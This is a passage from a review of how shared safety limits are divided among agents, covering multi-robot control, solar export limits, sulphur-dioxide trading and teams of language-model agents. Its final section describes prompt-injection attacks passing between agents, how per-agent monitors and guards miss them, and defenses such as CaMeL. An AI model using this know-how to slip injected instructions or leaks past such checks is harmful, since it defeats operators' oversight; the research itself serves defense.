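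In exchange, the agents have to communicate continually, each sending its neighbours two numbers per shared constraint at every update. In a test with nine agents and three shared constraints, each agent sent six numbers, whereas an earlier method required the best-connected agent to send 24. The values of *y* act as a shared signal, and an inspector with a record of them can still check each agent separately.

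The agents must also update at the same moment. If robot 1 uses its new limit of 3 while robot 2 still uses its old limit of 2, they can reach a total of 5. A designer could have the robot whose limit is falling slow down first, and have the other wait for confirmation before using its higher limit.

A second simulation compared four controllers as nine agents moved from one formation to another under two limits on their combined positions. The agents completed the move with all four controllers, but violated both limits when they had no filter. They violated neither with a central filter, fixed shares or adjustable shares. Adjustable shares let the team get closer to the limits than fixed shares did and changed the agents' intended movements much less. The method assumes that every agent can satisfy its own inequality whatever the values of *y*, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge can be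 restrictive. The agents in this simulation could move at any velocity, but a robot that cannot reverse, for example, cannot obey a negative speed limit.

### Protecting a neighbour

Sometimes an agent's safety depends on controls that only its neighbour has. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents on a line. A formation rule pushes them towards a separation of 1.4, but agent 2 must stay within 0.5 of the centre and has no control of its own. It would drift out of its safe zone unless agent 1 moved away fast enough to stop the formation rule from pushing it. A safety rule for agent 2 alone would be useless, like the rule in the Connector task that made one agent responsible for a cell only its partner could enter.

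In a second version, both agents have controls and both must stay within 0.5 of the centre. They can therefore be at most 1 apart, which is less than the separation the formation rule demands. Butler and colleagues use Tan and colleagues' auxiliary variables to divide the work of keeping both agents safe. Agents may need to exchange these variables with their neighbours' neighbours as well.

They then add an altruism condition based on Hamilton's rule from biology, under which helping a relative is worthwhile if the benefit, weighted by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost. They replace relatedness with the ratio of the two agents' safety importance. An agent's importance is a weight set by the designer divided by the agent's remaining safety margin, so an agent in greater danger gets more help.

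Butler and colleagues simulated only two agents on a line, giving agent 2 a weight of 1,000 and agent 1 a weight of 1. Both agents stayed safe, and agent 2 had a wider range of safe controls than it did without the altruism condition. They also proved that an agent's range does not shrink if that agent is far more important than all the agents around it. Both results concern a single agent's range, and the simulations did not measure whether the wider range let the team achieve more.

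### Comparisons with a joint controller

Zhu, Stürz and colleagues (2020) measured the loss directly in *Trajectory Optimization for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems using Decentralized Learning Model Predictive Control*. Three simulated vehicles had to cross paths and reach their destinations as quickly as possible without communicating on the way. Before each run, a coordinator used data from earlier runs to give each vehicle its own set of safe positions for each moment. Any combination of positions from the vehicles' sets for the same moment was safe, so the allowed combinations formed a product set.

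The three vehicles needed 296 time steps on the first run, when they took turns to cross. They needed 122 on the next run and settled at 50 after six rounds of improvement. A centralised controller for all three needed 48, so the separate controllers ended up taking about 4% more time steps. Planning each step took an average of 3.4 seconds with separate controllers and 20.5 seconds with the central one.

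The small gap reflects favourable conditions. The vehicles repeated exactly the same trip, so the coordinator could fit the sets to one good solution, much as a designer who knows the best joint action can choose masks that lose nothing. The earlier runs show how much poor sets can reduce performance. Zhu and colleagues tested only one arrangement of vehicles, and neither controller was guaranteed to find the fastest solution.

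Xu and colleagues compared their safety filter with three existing kinds in simulations on maps of a real roundabout and intersection. Theirs prevented every collision, while the others either allowed collisions, lost their safety guarantee or braked fully far more often. The filters differ in how far ahead they look and how they intervene, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking each vehicle separately.

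They also tested their controllers in recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles. The median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers', and there were no collisions. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but the comparison with human drivers doesn't show how much time is lost by checking each vehicle separately, because a joint filter might have saved more.

Other recent experiments have similar gaps. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained agents to cover a set of landmarks without safety constraints. They then trained a neural network to correct each agent's actions by imitating a conventional barrier-function filter. The network takes account of nearby agents and runs faster than the filter, which must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

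| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks reached | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 31.2% | 84.8% | −900 |
| Neural barrier function | 3.3% | 82.9% | −938 |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | 8.4% | 80.9% | −960 |
| Constrained policy updates | 2.3% | 72.7% | −1,019 |

The neural barrier function removed about nine tenths of the violations, and agents using it reached almost as many landmarks as the unconstrained agents. Its violation rate was still 3.3%, although Deng and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing zero violations. A network that imitates a safe controller is not itself guaranteed to be safe. It is also unclear what the violation rate counts, because their formula does not match their figures. None of the four methods was a joint filter, so the two-point drop in landmarks reached could come from safety itself, from separate corrections or from imperfect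 imitation.

*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) measured how often a robot's own safety problem had no solution in teams of 10, 20 and 30 robots that differ in how they can move. One of the baseline methods assumed the worst velocity that each neighbour could have, which is a unilateral limit. All the baselines were decentralised, so the comparison can show which way of separating the checks works best, but not how often a joint filter would have found a solution.

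### Safe robots that never arrive

Suppose the two robots in the corridor are now exactly 5 metres apart and each has a desired forward speed of 1 metre per second. The margin is zero, so the joint limit is *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 0. The permitted speeds closest to the desired ones are 0 and 0, so both robots stop. Nothing changes at the next step, so they stay there forever, which is called a deadlock.

Counting permitted actions does not reveal this loss. If the robots met head-on in an open hall, each could still safely move in half of all directions, including sideways around the other. They stay put because each keeps requesting to drive straight ahead, and the filter always selects the permitted controls closest to that request.

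A central filter and an equal split of the limit both set both robots' speeds to 0, so the robots never finish under either method. Dividing the limit is therefore not the cause, and comparing the two methods would show no gap. A central planner that looked further ahead could have one robot back into a side room and let the other pass. Tan and colleagues' method would not help, because it reproduces the central filter's output at each moment.

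An experiment in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this loss can be. Each agent has its own safety controller, which removes any part of the agent's intended movement that would break a constraint. The controller adds a variable to each constraint for its unused margin, so that the constraint's value and the margin always sum to zero. The combinations of states and margins that meet this condition form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the controller allows only movements along it. It treats the neighbours' movements as an outside influence that it has to cancel.

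Guo and colleagues tested agents that headed straight for their goals, first without the safety controller and then with it. In a third version, a learned policy gave each agent a series of intermediate destinations, while the safety controller stayed the same. An agent succeeded if it reached its goal and remained safe throughout:

| Task | Success, no safety controller | Success, safety controller | Success, safety controller and learned destinations | Safe but did not arrive, safety controller | Safe but did not arrive, with learned destinations |
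|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2% | 49.2% | 87.3% | 48.4% | 12.5% |
| LidarTarget | 59.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| LidarLine | 33.1% | 48.2% | 85.8% | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| LidarBicycle | 59.2% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 42.5% | 33.9% |
| LinearDrone | 40.0% | 42.9% | 93.7% | 56.7% | 6.1% |
| CrazyFlie | 74.2% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

In LidarSpread, the safety controller kept 97.6% of agents safe, but nearly half of all agents stayed safe without reaching their goals. The learned destinations raised the success rate from 49% to 87% without loosening any safety rule, so most of the loss in that task came from how the agents acted within the rules rather than from the rules themselves. In LidarTarget, the learned destinations barely helped, and over a quarter of the agents still did not reach their goals.

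Guo and colleagues compared their system with other learning methods but not with a joint check, so it is unknown how many of the remaining agents would have reached their goals under a central filter or planner. A few agents still became unsafe, which the researchers attribute to discrete time steps, limited observation and a controller that considers only the nearest neighbours.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) found that deadlock also occurs on real vehicles. In its hardware experiment with several vehicles, deadlock occurred with every barrier-function method tested. Two vehicles counted as deadlocked if their headings stayed similar for one second. A separate controller then took over for another second to move them apart, and its commands still passed through the safety filter. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*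 (2025) reports that a decentralised controller resolved deadlocks in simulation and on real robots.

A robot can often detect a possible deadlock alone. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) counts a robot as deadlocked if it has almost stopped before reaching its goal, and gets it moving again with a small change in velocity. The proof that exactly one suitable change exists assumes that the two robots have different velocities, so it does not cover two robots that have both stopped completely. Those robots need some way to break the tie, as did the two identical robots that kept choosing the same charging bay.

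A fixed priority breaks ties but always makes the same robot wait. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use preferences instead. Their robots travel along corridors that meet in a conflict zone, which only one robot may occupy at a time. A central controller balances each robot's desired acceleration against a table of numerical preferences for which robot should yield to which. These preferences affect the robots' speeds before the safety limit does, so one robot usually slows down early and the other goes through. A robot that would normally yield can still go first.

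Rostomyan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the table and on the robots' desired controls, the team can never halt completely before any robot has cleared the zone. Even a joint controller therefore needs extra conditions to rule out deadlock. Because this controller has to observe every robot, the result does not show that separate rules can also prevent deadlock.

### When a robot ignores its limit

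Dividing a limit makes each robot rely on the others to keep to their shares, as agents under a contract do. Suppose the corridor robots start 9 metres apart with an equal split, and robot 2 malfunctions and keeps driving at 2 metres per second. Robot 1 drives at its limit, which is half of the remaining margin. After 1.4 seconds the robots are closer than the minimum distance of 5 metres, even though robot 1 has followed its rule.

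Unlike a fixed mask, robot 1's limit responds to what has happened. Once the margin is negative, the limit is negative too, so robot 1 has to reverse. If it can reverse at 2 metres per second, the distance levels off at just over 1 metre. The team breaks its safety rule but avoids a crash, because the designer chose a minimum distance large enough to absorb the error.

A joint filter with access to robot 2's actual speed would have made robot 1 slow down and reverse earlier, and the robots would have stayed at least 5 metres apart. Robot 1 could do the same alone if it could measure robot 2's speed. But if both robots used such a rule, they might speed up at the same moment, each relying on the other's previous speed. Unilateral limits avoid this because they are set for the other robot's top speed, so they stopped both robots at 9 metres.

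Guo and colleagues' controllers rely on teammates in a similar way. They require a robot to keep a braking distance of *v*²/(2*a*), plus a fixed margin, where *v* is its closing speed and *a* is the available deceleration. When two robots approach each other, the controllers double *a* because both can brake. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, if each robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the braking distance is 4 metres instead of 8. The robots can work closer together, but if one fails to brake, the other has only half the braking distance it needs.

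## Limits on individual participants in power grids and emissions markets

Electricity companies and pollution regulators also have to divide a shared limit among many participants and check each one separately. Two such systems have run long enough for researchers to estimate the losses their rules cause. One limits how much solar power households can send into the grid, and the other limits sulphur dioxide from power stations.

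Power grids and emissions markets involve real money and some participants who break the rules, which simulations usually leave out. But a grid or market operates under only one set of rules at a time, so researchers have to model what would have happened under another. The participants are also households and power companies, not AI agents.

### Fixed export limits for rooftop solar

A home with solar panels exports its unused power to the grid. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Export Services in 2025* (2026) counts 3.1 million customers with this kind of connection. Panels in the same area all produce the most power around midday, and their combined exports raise the voltage on the local lines. In South Australia, the voltage at a customer's connection must not exceed 253 volts, but that voltage depends on what all the nearby homes export.

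The traditional solution is a fixed export limit for each home, which the grid company can check at that home's meter. Like other fixed masks, these limits have to be safe even when every home exports the maximum. Companies therefore set them for the worst case, typically a mild, sunny day in spring.

SA Power Networks, which distributes electricity in South Australia, used to let each new solar system export 5 kilowatts (kW) per phase (one of the live wires that supply a home). According to the company's *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023), the existing grid could support only 1.5 kW per customer in the long run if all the limits were fixed. A home with 4 kW to spare could then not export 2.5 kW of it, even when the grid had spare capacity.

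### Limits recalculated every 15 minutes

The alternative is a dynamic operating envelope, which AEMO's *Fairness in DOE Objective Functions* defines as a dynamic limit on exports or imports at the customer's connection. AEMO is Australia's energy market operator. In a trial that began in 2021, SA Power Networks gave new solar customers in congested areas a choice between a fixed limit of 1.5 kW per phase and a flexible limit of between 1.5 and 10 kW. It sets the flexible limits as follows:

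1. Every 15 minutes during the day, software estimates how much power each home is using and generating.
2. It adds up these estimates for each local transformer and compares the total with the amount that part of the grid can take.
3. It divides the remaining capacity equally among the homes with flexible limits, but gives no home more than its inverter, the device that connects the panels to the grid, can supply.
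4. It shares out whatever is left over and sends each home its limit through the internet.

Suppose a transformer can take 30 kW from five homes whose inverters can supply 3, 5, 8, 10 and 10 kW. An equal share is 6 kW. The two smallest systems leave 4 kW of their shares unused, so the company can raise the limit for the other three homes to 7.3 kW. It can still check each home at its own meter. Tan and colleagues' robots adjusted their shares similarly, but by negotiating with their neighbours instead of relying on a central computer.

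In the trial, homes received a limit of 10 kW or their inverter's full capacity 99.4% of the time. Flexible limits let homes export about 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) more energy than the fixed limit would have. In January and February 2023, homes exported well over twice as much as the fixed limit would have allowed.

SA Power Networks calculated these gains by comparing recorded exports with what the same homes could have exported under the fixed limit. The comparison requires few assumptions, but households with a fixed limit might have bought smaller systems or used more of their power at home.

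The trial did not include a joint check, but one could have added very little while homes had their full limits, because those limits already allowed nearly everything the homes could export. Most of any remaining optimality gap must have come from the other 0.6% of the time and from periods when homes had lost their connection.

AusNet, a grid company in Victoria, tested flexible limits on more congested parts of its grid. Most of the roughly 30 participants previously could not export anything. By July 2023, the participants had together exported about 155 MWh. The trial report's summary describes all of this as additional energy, but a few participants could already export a little. One of them, whose fixed limit had been 2.09 kW, exported 60% more with a flexible limit.

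AusNet's limits were below the inverters' capacity about 75% of the time, though not always because of the grid. Only 12% of the limits came from the calculated capacity of the local substation. Another 33% were intermediate steps in a method that raised limits gradually while checking the effect on voltage. AusNet found no breaches of the voltage limits at customers' connections and concluded that its method could be less cautious.

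An equal division can also waste capacity, because exports from the far end of a line contribute more to the voltage problem. Suppose one home is near the transformer and another is at the end of the line. To keep the voltage safe, the near home's exports plus twice the far home's must not exceed 12 kW. Equal limits would be 4 kW each, or 8 kW in total. Limits of 10 kW for the near home and 1 kW for the far home would allow 11 kW in total, but the far home could export only a tenth as much as the near one. SA Power Networks uses equal limits, which a small majority of participants in an industry consultation had preferred.

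### When the connection fails

In South Australia, the software that calculated the limits was running for 99.6% of daylight hours, but the devices in homes could communicate only 89.3% of the time, partly because some inverters shut down in weak morning and evening light. A home that loses its connection falls back to a limit of 1.5 kW. When an incorrect weather reading stopped the calculation during the trial, nearly all the homes fell back to 1.5 kW about an hour later and stayed there until the software recovered.

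This fallback keeps the grid safe because the calculated limits never go below 1.5 kW, so the software always reserves at least that much for each home. As in the two-agent example with a one-bit signal, a missing message reduces the return but not safety. Full limits were available 99.4% of the time, so lost connections may have wasted more energy than congestion did.

SA Power Networks later decided to let homes go four hours, instead of 30 minutes, without new limits before they fall back. This should save energy during short outages, but homes may follow outdated limits for longer. In some places the grid cannot guarantee even 1.5 kW. The company's *Solar Flexible Exports* gives a lower limit of zero for homes on certain rural lines and a few other properties.

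The local calculation also leaves out risks to the wider grid. In November 2022, the power link between South Australia and Victoria went offline, so South Australia could not send its surplus power to other states. SA Power Networks overrode the calculated export limits and set them to zero on three days. A home without a data connection would not have received this order and could have kept exporting 1.5 kW. The company also raised the voltage from its substations to reduce rooftop generation, which does not require a message to each home.

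### Compliance and growth

Devices in the South Australian trial stayed within their limits in more than 99.97% of five-minute intervals. In Victoria, homes exceeded their limits in 1.4% of intervals, or 0.04% when AusNet excluded one faulty installation. These figures cover only devices that were reporting data. They are also weak evidence about AI agents, because an inverter runs fixed software, whereas a learning agent might discover that it gains by exceeding its limit.

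Compliance was much worse outside the trial. SA Power Networks' *Consumer Energy Resource Compliance for Small-Embedded Generation 2026* reports that about 40% of small sites met its requirements in 2022, and 90% do now. The requirements include registration and testing, so a site could fail without exporting too much. Still, a rule that can be checked from one meter is of little use unless someone checks it. The company now holds any site that fails registration and testing to its default limit of 0 or 1.5 kW, according to *Flexible Exports offered to all customers in South Australia*.

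Flexible limits are popular where they are available. SA Power Networks' *Powering ahead* (2025) says that more than 88% of eligible customers have chosen them over a lower fixed limit. But the Australian Energy Regulator's *Network performance report 2026* found that only about 20,000 customers had them in 2025, less than 1% of those who can export. Over 90% of these customers were with SA Power Networks.

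The gains per home will probably shrink as more homes adopt flexible limits. Existing customers can keep their old fixed limits, so homes with flexible limits have to share the remaining capacity. SA Power Networks expects export capacity to fall gradually for most customers and sharply for a small group. The limits also become harder to calculate as more homes take part. AusNet considers its statistical method suitable until about 30% of customers have flexible limits, after which it would need a more detailed model of the grid.

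### Tradable permits for sulphur dioxide

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations causes acid rain and forms fine particles that harm health. In 1990, the United States passed a law to cut these emissions to 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level. Under the resulting Acid Rain Program, each generating unit received a fixed number of allowances every year and had to hold one for each ton it emitted. Owners could sell allowances, buy more or save them for later years.

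The regulator could check each unit by comparing its allowances with its measured emissions. Trades moved allowances between units without creating any, so total emissions over time could not exceed the number of allowances issued. The check also depended on accurate measurement. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues note in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (2000) that continuous monitors recorded about 7% more emissions in 1995 than estimates based on fuel use.

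Suppose two units each emit 100 tons, and together they must cut their emissions in half. Each ton costs $100 to eliminate at the first unit and $500 at the second. If each unit must cut 50 tons, the total cost is $30,000. If they can trade, the first can cut all 100 tons and sell its 50 allowances to the second, which reduces the total cost to $10,000. The regulator does not need to know either unit's costs, because both owners profit from the trade at any price between $100 and $500 per allowance.

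### How much trading saved

Carlson and colleagues estimated each unit's cost of cutting emissions from data on fuel, labour and equipment. They then compared trading with a uniform standard, which sets the same maximum emissions per unit of fuel energy for every generating unit. The figures are in millions of 1995 dollars:

| Year | Uniform standard | Cheapest outcome with trading | Estimated actual cost |
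|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 802 | 552 | 832 |
| 1996 | 777 | 571 | 910 |
| 2010 (forecast) | 1,820 | 1,040 | – |

Trading was forecast to save $784 million in 2010, or 43% of the cost of the uniform standard. Part of the saving arises because the uniform standard would have cut emissions slightly more than trading. Forcing plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases, would have cost $2.6 billion. Half of the saving from replacing forced scrubbing with trading would therefore have come from letting owners choose how to meet a standard.

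But in the first two years, the actual cost was higher than the modelled cost of a uniform standard. Few owners traded, some had long-term fuel contracts, and some state regulators made it easier for companies to recover the cost of scrubbers than the cost of allowances. This early result resembles learner failure in simulated teams.

The saving from trading also depends on how much the cost of cutting emissions differs between participants. Low-sulphur coal became cheaper to transport by rail during this period, which made it easier for distant plants to cut emissions. Costs fell and became more similar across plants, so shifting cuts between them saved less. Carlson and colleagues warn that much of the fall in costs that officials credited to trading came from cheaper coal and better technology, which would also have lowered costs under a uniform standard.

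Chan, Chupp and colleagues studied the mature market in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2017). They modelled the choices of 761 coal-fired units in 2002 and predicted what the same units would have done under a uniform standard with the same total emissions. Trading reduced costs by about $200 million, roughly 20% of what the units spent on compliance, and reduced the health damage from these units by $170 million.

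This saving is much smaller than Carlson and colleagues' forecast, partly because the standard in the comparison was looser. The 761 units emitted 40% more than their allowances for that year covered, mostly by buying extra allowances from other units. Some owners also missed cheaper options. Fourteen units had installed scrubbers after 1995 at a cost of $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, when an allowance cost about $160. Chan and colleagues estimate that this added $88 million to costs in 2002. They consider the $200 million saving a lower bound because it leaves out benefits such as being able to keep allowances for later.

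### A cap that ignored where the harm occurred

The comparison with a uniform standard leaves out the units that sold allowances to the 761, so it does not show the full effect of trading on health. Chan and colleagues therefore made a second comparison covering every unit in the program. In the no-trade scenario, each unit emitted only what its own allowances permitted, including any saved allowances it used that year. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, so only their location differed.

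Trading increased health damage by $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, and caused an estimated 386 additional deaths in 2002. Sellers were more often in sparsely populated areas west of the Mississippi River, while buyers were mainly in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. The dollar figure depends on how researchers value a death and how deadly they assume the particles are. Under Chan and colleagues' alternative assumptions, the increase ranged from $0.75 billion to $3.4 billion.

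Chan and colleagues point out that subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million saving would be misleading. The $2.1 billion covers all units and compares trading with no trading, while the $200 million covers 761 units and compares trading with a uniform standard. The two figures therefore do not show that the program did more harm than good.

The extra harm arose because the cap treated every ton as equally harmful, not because each unit was checked separately. A joint check that enforced the same cap would have allowed the same trades. The program was originally meant to reduce acid rain, and researchers recognised the scale of the health benefits only later. Fixed allocations would have kept more emissions away from large populations, although the regulator had based them on past fuel use, not on health.

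The plants' costs also made the shift predictable. Most low-sulphur coal comes from western states and is expensive to transport, so eastern plants had more reason to buy allowances than to cut emissions. The plants that gained most from extra allowances therefore tended to be those whose emissions did the most harm.

Chan and colleagues recommend considering trading ratios, which set the number of allowances a plant needs according to the harm its emissions cause. If a ton emitted in Pennsylvania did three times as much damage as a ton emitted in Wyoming, a plant in Pennsylvania would need three allowances from Wyoming to emit one more ton. The regulator could still check each plant separately, but it would have to estimate the damage from each location in advance, and the ratios would leave out harms not yet discovered.

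## Teams of language-model agents under individual permissions and monitors

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by choosing and using tools such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser. Operators can find it harder to check whether an agent's message reveals too much than to measure whether a home exports too much power, because what counts as revealing too much can depend on where the information came from and who reads it next.

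In one increasingly common kind of team, an orchestrating agent receives the user's request and hands parts of it to specialists. Each specialist treats the orchestrator as its user, and the orchestrator treats each specialist as another tool (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

### How operators oversee a team

The simplest restriction is a mask, a list of the tools an agent may use. In MultiAgentDojo, a test environment that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, one team has an email agent with nine tools, a calendar agent with seven and a file agent with eight.

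Operators can add a guard that examines each tool call before it runs, or a monitor that reads everything one agent has received and done. They can also place a check at the orchestrator that covers the instructions it sends and the results it gets back, but not what the specialists do in between. In a few recent designs, a monitor reads the messages and actions of the whole team.

| Arrangement | What the checker can see | Closest equivalent |
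|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Which tools one agent tries to use | Per-agent rule (a fixed mask) |
| Guard on tool calls | One proposed call | Per-agent rule |
| Monitor of one agent's record | Everything one agent has received and done | Per-agent rule with memory |
| Check at the orchestrator | Instructions sent and results returned | Partial joint check |
| Guard over the whole team | All messages and actions | Joint check |

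Language-model agents often act one after another, so a joint action may take several steps. Suppose one agent can read confidential sales records and another can publish pages on the company's website. Each action is harmless alone, but together they could leak the records. If action 1 means reading for the first agent and publishing for the second, this is the familiar example in which only (1,1) is unsafe. Unilateral permissions forbid both actions, and even well-chosen fixed permissions must forbid one. A check that traced the source of the published text could allow both, as long as the page did not draw on the records.

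Taking turns also makes limited observation the likely cause of any loss, as it is for supervisors that disable events one at a time. By the time the second agent tries to publish, the first has already acted, so a check on the second agent could take that into account if it had the information. Independent choice matters more when agents work in parallel, or when the operator fixes their permissions before the task begins.

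### What individual restrictions cost

Dividing the tools among several agents seems by itself to reduce capability only slightly, if at all. Peters-Gill and colleagues created MultiAgentDojo by taking 97 tasks designed for a single agent with many tools and splitting the tools among two to four specialists. Averaged over five models, agents completed 71.0% of the tasks in the original version and 71.7% in the new one. The change ranged from a loss of 4.1 percentage points to a gain of 5.2, within the margin of error for every model. One would expect this because the orchestrator can still ask the right specialist to use any tool, so limiting what each agent can do does not rule out any joint action.

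Restricting how agents use information reduces capability much more. CaMeL, a 2025 design, protects an agent against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. It uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. The second reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. Hidden instructions can therefore affect the content the agent handles and which of the program's existing branches it follows, but they cannot add steps.

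Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in a team its own CaMeL protection and tested the team on 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Even with this loss of capability, the individual rules did not make the team safe. Text that one agent had treated as untrusted could reach a second agent as part of an instruction from the orchestrator, which the second agent was supposed to trust. Every agent had followed its own rule and the result was still unsafe, so the product set of individually acceptable behaviour was not inside the joint safe set.

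The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The software around each agent blocks any outgoing instruction that depends on anything a tool has returned. Data still gets through, with a record of its origin, but the model that plans the receiving agent's actions cannot read it. An inspector can check this rule from the sender's own program and messages, so it remains per-agent. The receiver relies on the sender to follow it, as agents under a contract rely on each other's promises.

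The extra rule reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. These differences were within the margin of error. It also stopped the remaining attacks in MultiAgentDojo:

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL for each agent | Successful attacks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
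| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two models that lost the least capability also had the least to gain against these attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score does not show that it would resist stronger attacks.

Most of the lost tasks could probably have been done without a forbidden joint action. The planning model has to write its program before it sees what the tools return, which makes some tasks harder even for an agent working alone. The protected agents performed reasonably well only after the researchers added descriptions of each tool's output format. Only the last 3.2 points came from a rule about communication between agents.

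These figures compare the team with one that had no CaMeL protection, not with one under a joint check, so they are not optimality gaps. They do suggest that a joint check could have recovered at most roughly 25 points on average, or 14 for the two strongest models, assuming it would not have helped the team complete more tasks than it did with no protection. How much it would have recovered is unknown.

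### When the rule is to keep a secret

Agents that work for different owners often have to cooperate without revealing everything they know. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 100 scenarios. In each one, two agents with private information shared a goal, such as arranging a schedule without revealing another company's meetings. Each agent had its own privacy rule, which a judge could mostly check from that agent's messages.

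The agent that started the conversation had a large effect on the results. The table shows averages over four different partners:

| Agent that started | Goal met, no privacy rules | Goal met, privacy rules | Goal met and all rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |

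The rules reduced the two stronger models' success by about 10 points. The weaker models did slightly better with privacy rules, and it is hard to see how the restriction itself would cause that.

The third column includes conversations in which an agent broke its rule, because nothing stopped it. GPT-5.1's success rate falls from 81.8% to 54.3% when we count only conversations in which the agents kept every rule. A strict filter might produce a similar loss, although agents might try again after the filter blocked a message.

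Park and colleagues used a language model to remove scenarios whose rules made the goal impossible. If that screening worked, every remaining scenario had a solution that respected both rules. The optimality gap was then zero, and these losses arose because the agents failed to find the solution, not because the rules forbade the necessary joint actions. This resembles learner failure in teams trained by trial and error.

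The conversations support this explanation. In about 35% of the cases that Park and colleagues sampled, agents were so vague that their partners could not use what they said. Invented details accounted for 41% of the sampled task failures. In both situations, the agent could have shared something useful without revealing the secret, such as a possible meeting time instead of the reason other times were not possible.

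Agents also had more trouble following rules that required them to disguise a specific value than rules that told them not to reveal part of their data. Privacy scores, where 1 means full compliance, were between 0.25 and 0.37 for the first kind and between 0.58 and 0.69 for the second. Task scores were similar for both. Asking the agents to reason step by step about privacy did not consistently help.

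### Blocking an action does not complete the task

Some of the lost capability comes from ordinary false alarms. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter for detecting hidden instructions cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%. Repeating the user's request in the prompt instead raised the share to 69.9%. GPT-4o is now an old model. It was also working alone, so the test did not measure joint actions, but it shows that a poorly chosen safeguard can greatly reduce capability even without a team to coordinate.

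Even when a monitor is right to block an action, the block can also leave the task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. Before each action, the agent's own model acted as a verifier, under separate instructions, and checked the action against company policy. If the verifier rejected the action, the agent could revise it, with up to three attempts per turn.

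In one study, a verifier intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke policy, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites this result as evidence that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure safe completion. The review rates the certainty of this evidence, which comes from that study alone, as very low.

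It would be easy to conclude from these two percentages that the verifier prevented agents from finishing their work safely. The results with no verifier show otherwise:

| Model and task | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed within policy, no verifier | Completed within policy, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
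| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Even without the verifier, the agents almost never completed a task within policy, and adding it changed little. The 94% interception rate, which comes from GPT-OSS-20B's shop tasks, is also a poor measure of protection, because the share of those tasks completed in breach of policy fell only from 21.2% to 20.9%.

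The clearest drawback was extra computation, since agents with a verifier processed between 2.0 and 2.8 times as much text as those without. Both models were small, so a stronger agent might respond better when an action is rejected. Still, a rule that removes one action cannot supply a good alternative. Guo and colleagues' robots had the same problem. Their safety controllers kept them from colliding, but nearly half of the robots never reached their destinations.

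### Policies that no single agent knows

The studies so far show how much capability restrictions remove. A different problem arises when an individual check does not have enough information to recognise a violation. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a secret engineering project called Titan. An engineering agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in Titan. A marketing agent, whose job is to tell customers about improvements, mentions the Titan fix in an email. The engineering agent has not told anyone outside the company, and the marketing agent does not know that the name is confidential.

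The marketing agent's record would look the same if Titan were an ordinary product. Any check that uses only this record must therefore block the email in both cases or allow it in both. Wu and Gong prove a general version of this. Co-observability fails for the same reason, since the supervisor that could stop an event cannot distinguish a dangerous history from a harmless one.

They tested eight models on 200 simulated office workflows with 17 agents from seven areas of a company. In 160 workflows, completing the request would break company policy, while the other 40 were legitimate. Each agent knew only the policies of its own area. Wu and Gong then added a checker that could consult other areas and measured how many violations remained:

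| Model | Violations, agents alone | Violations, with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
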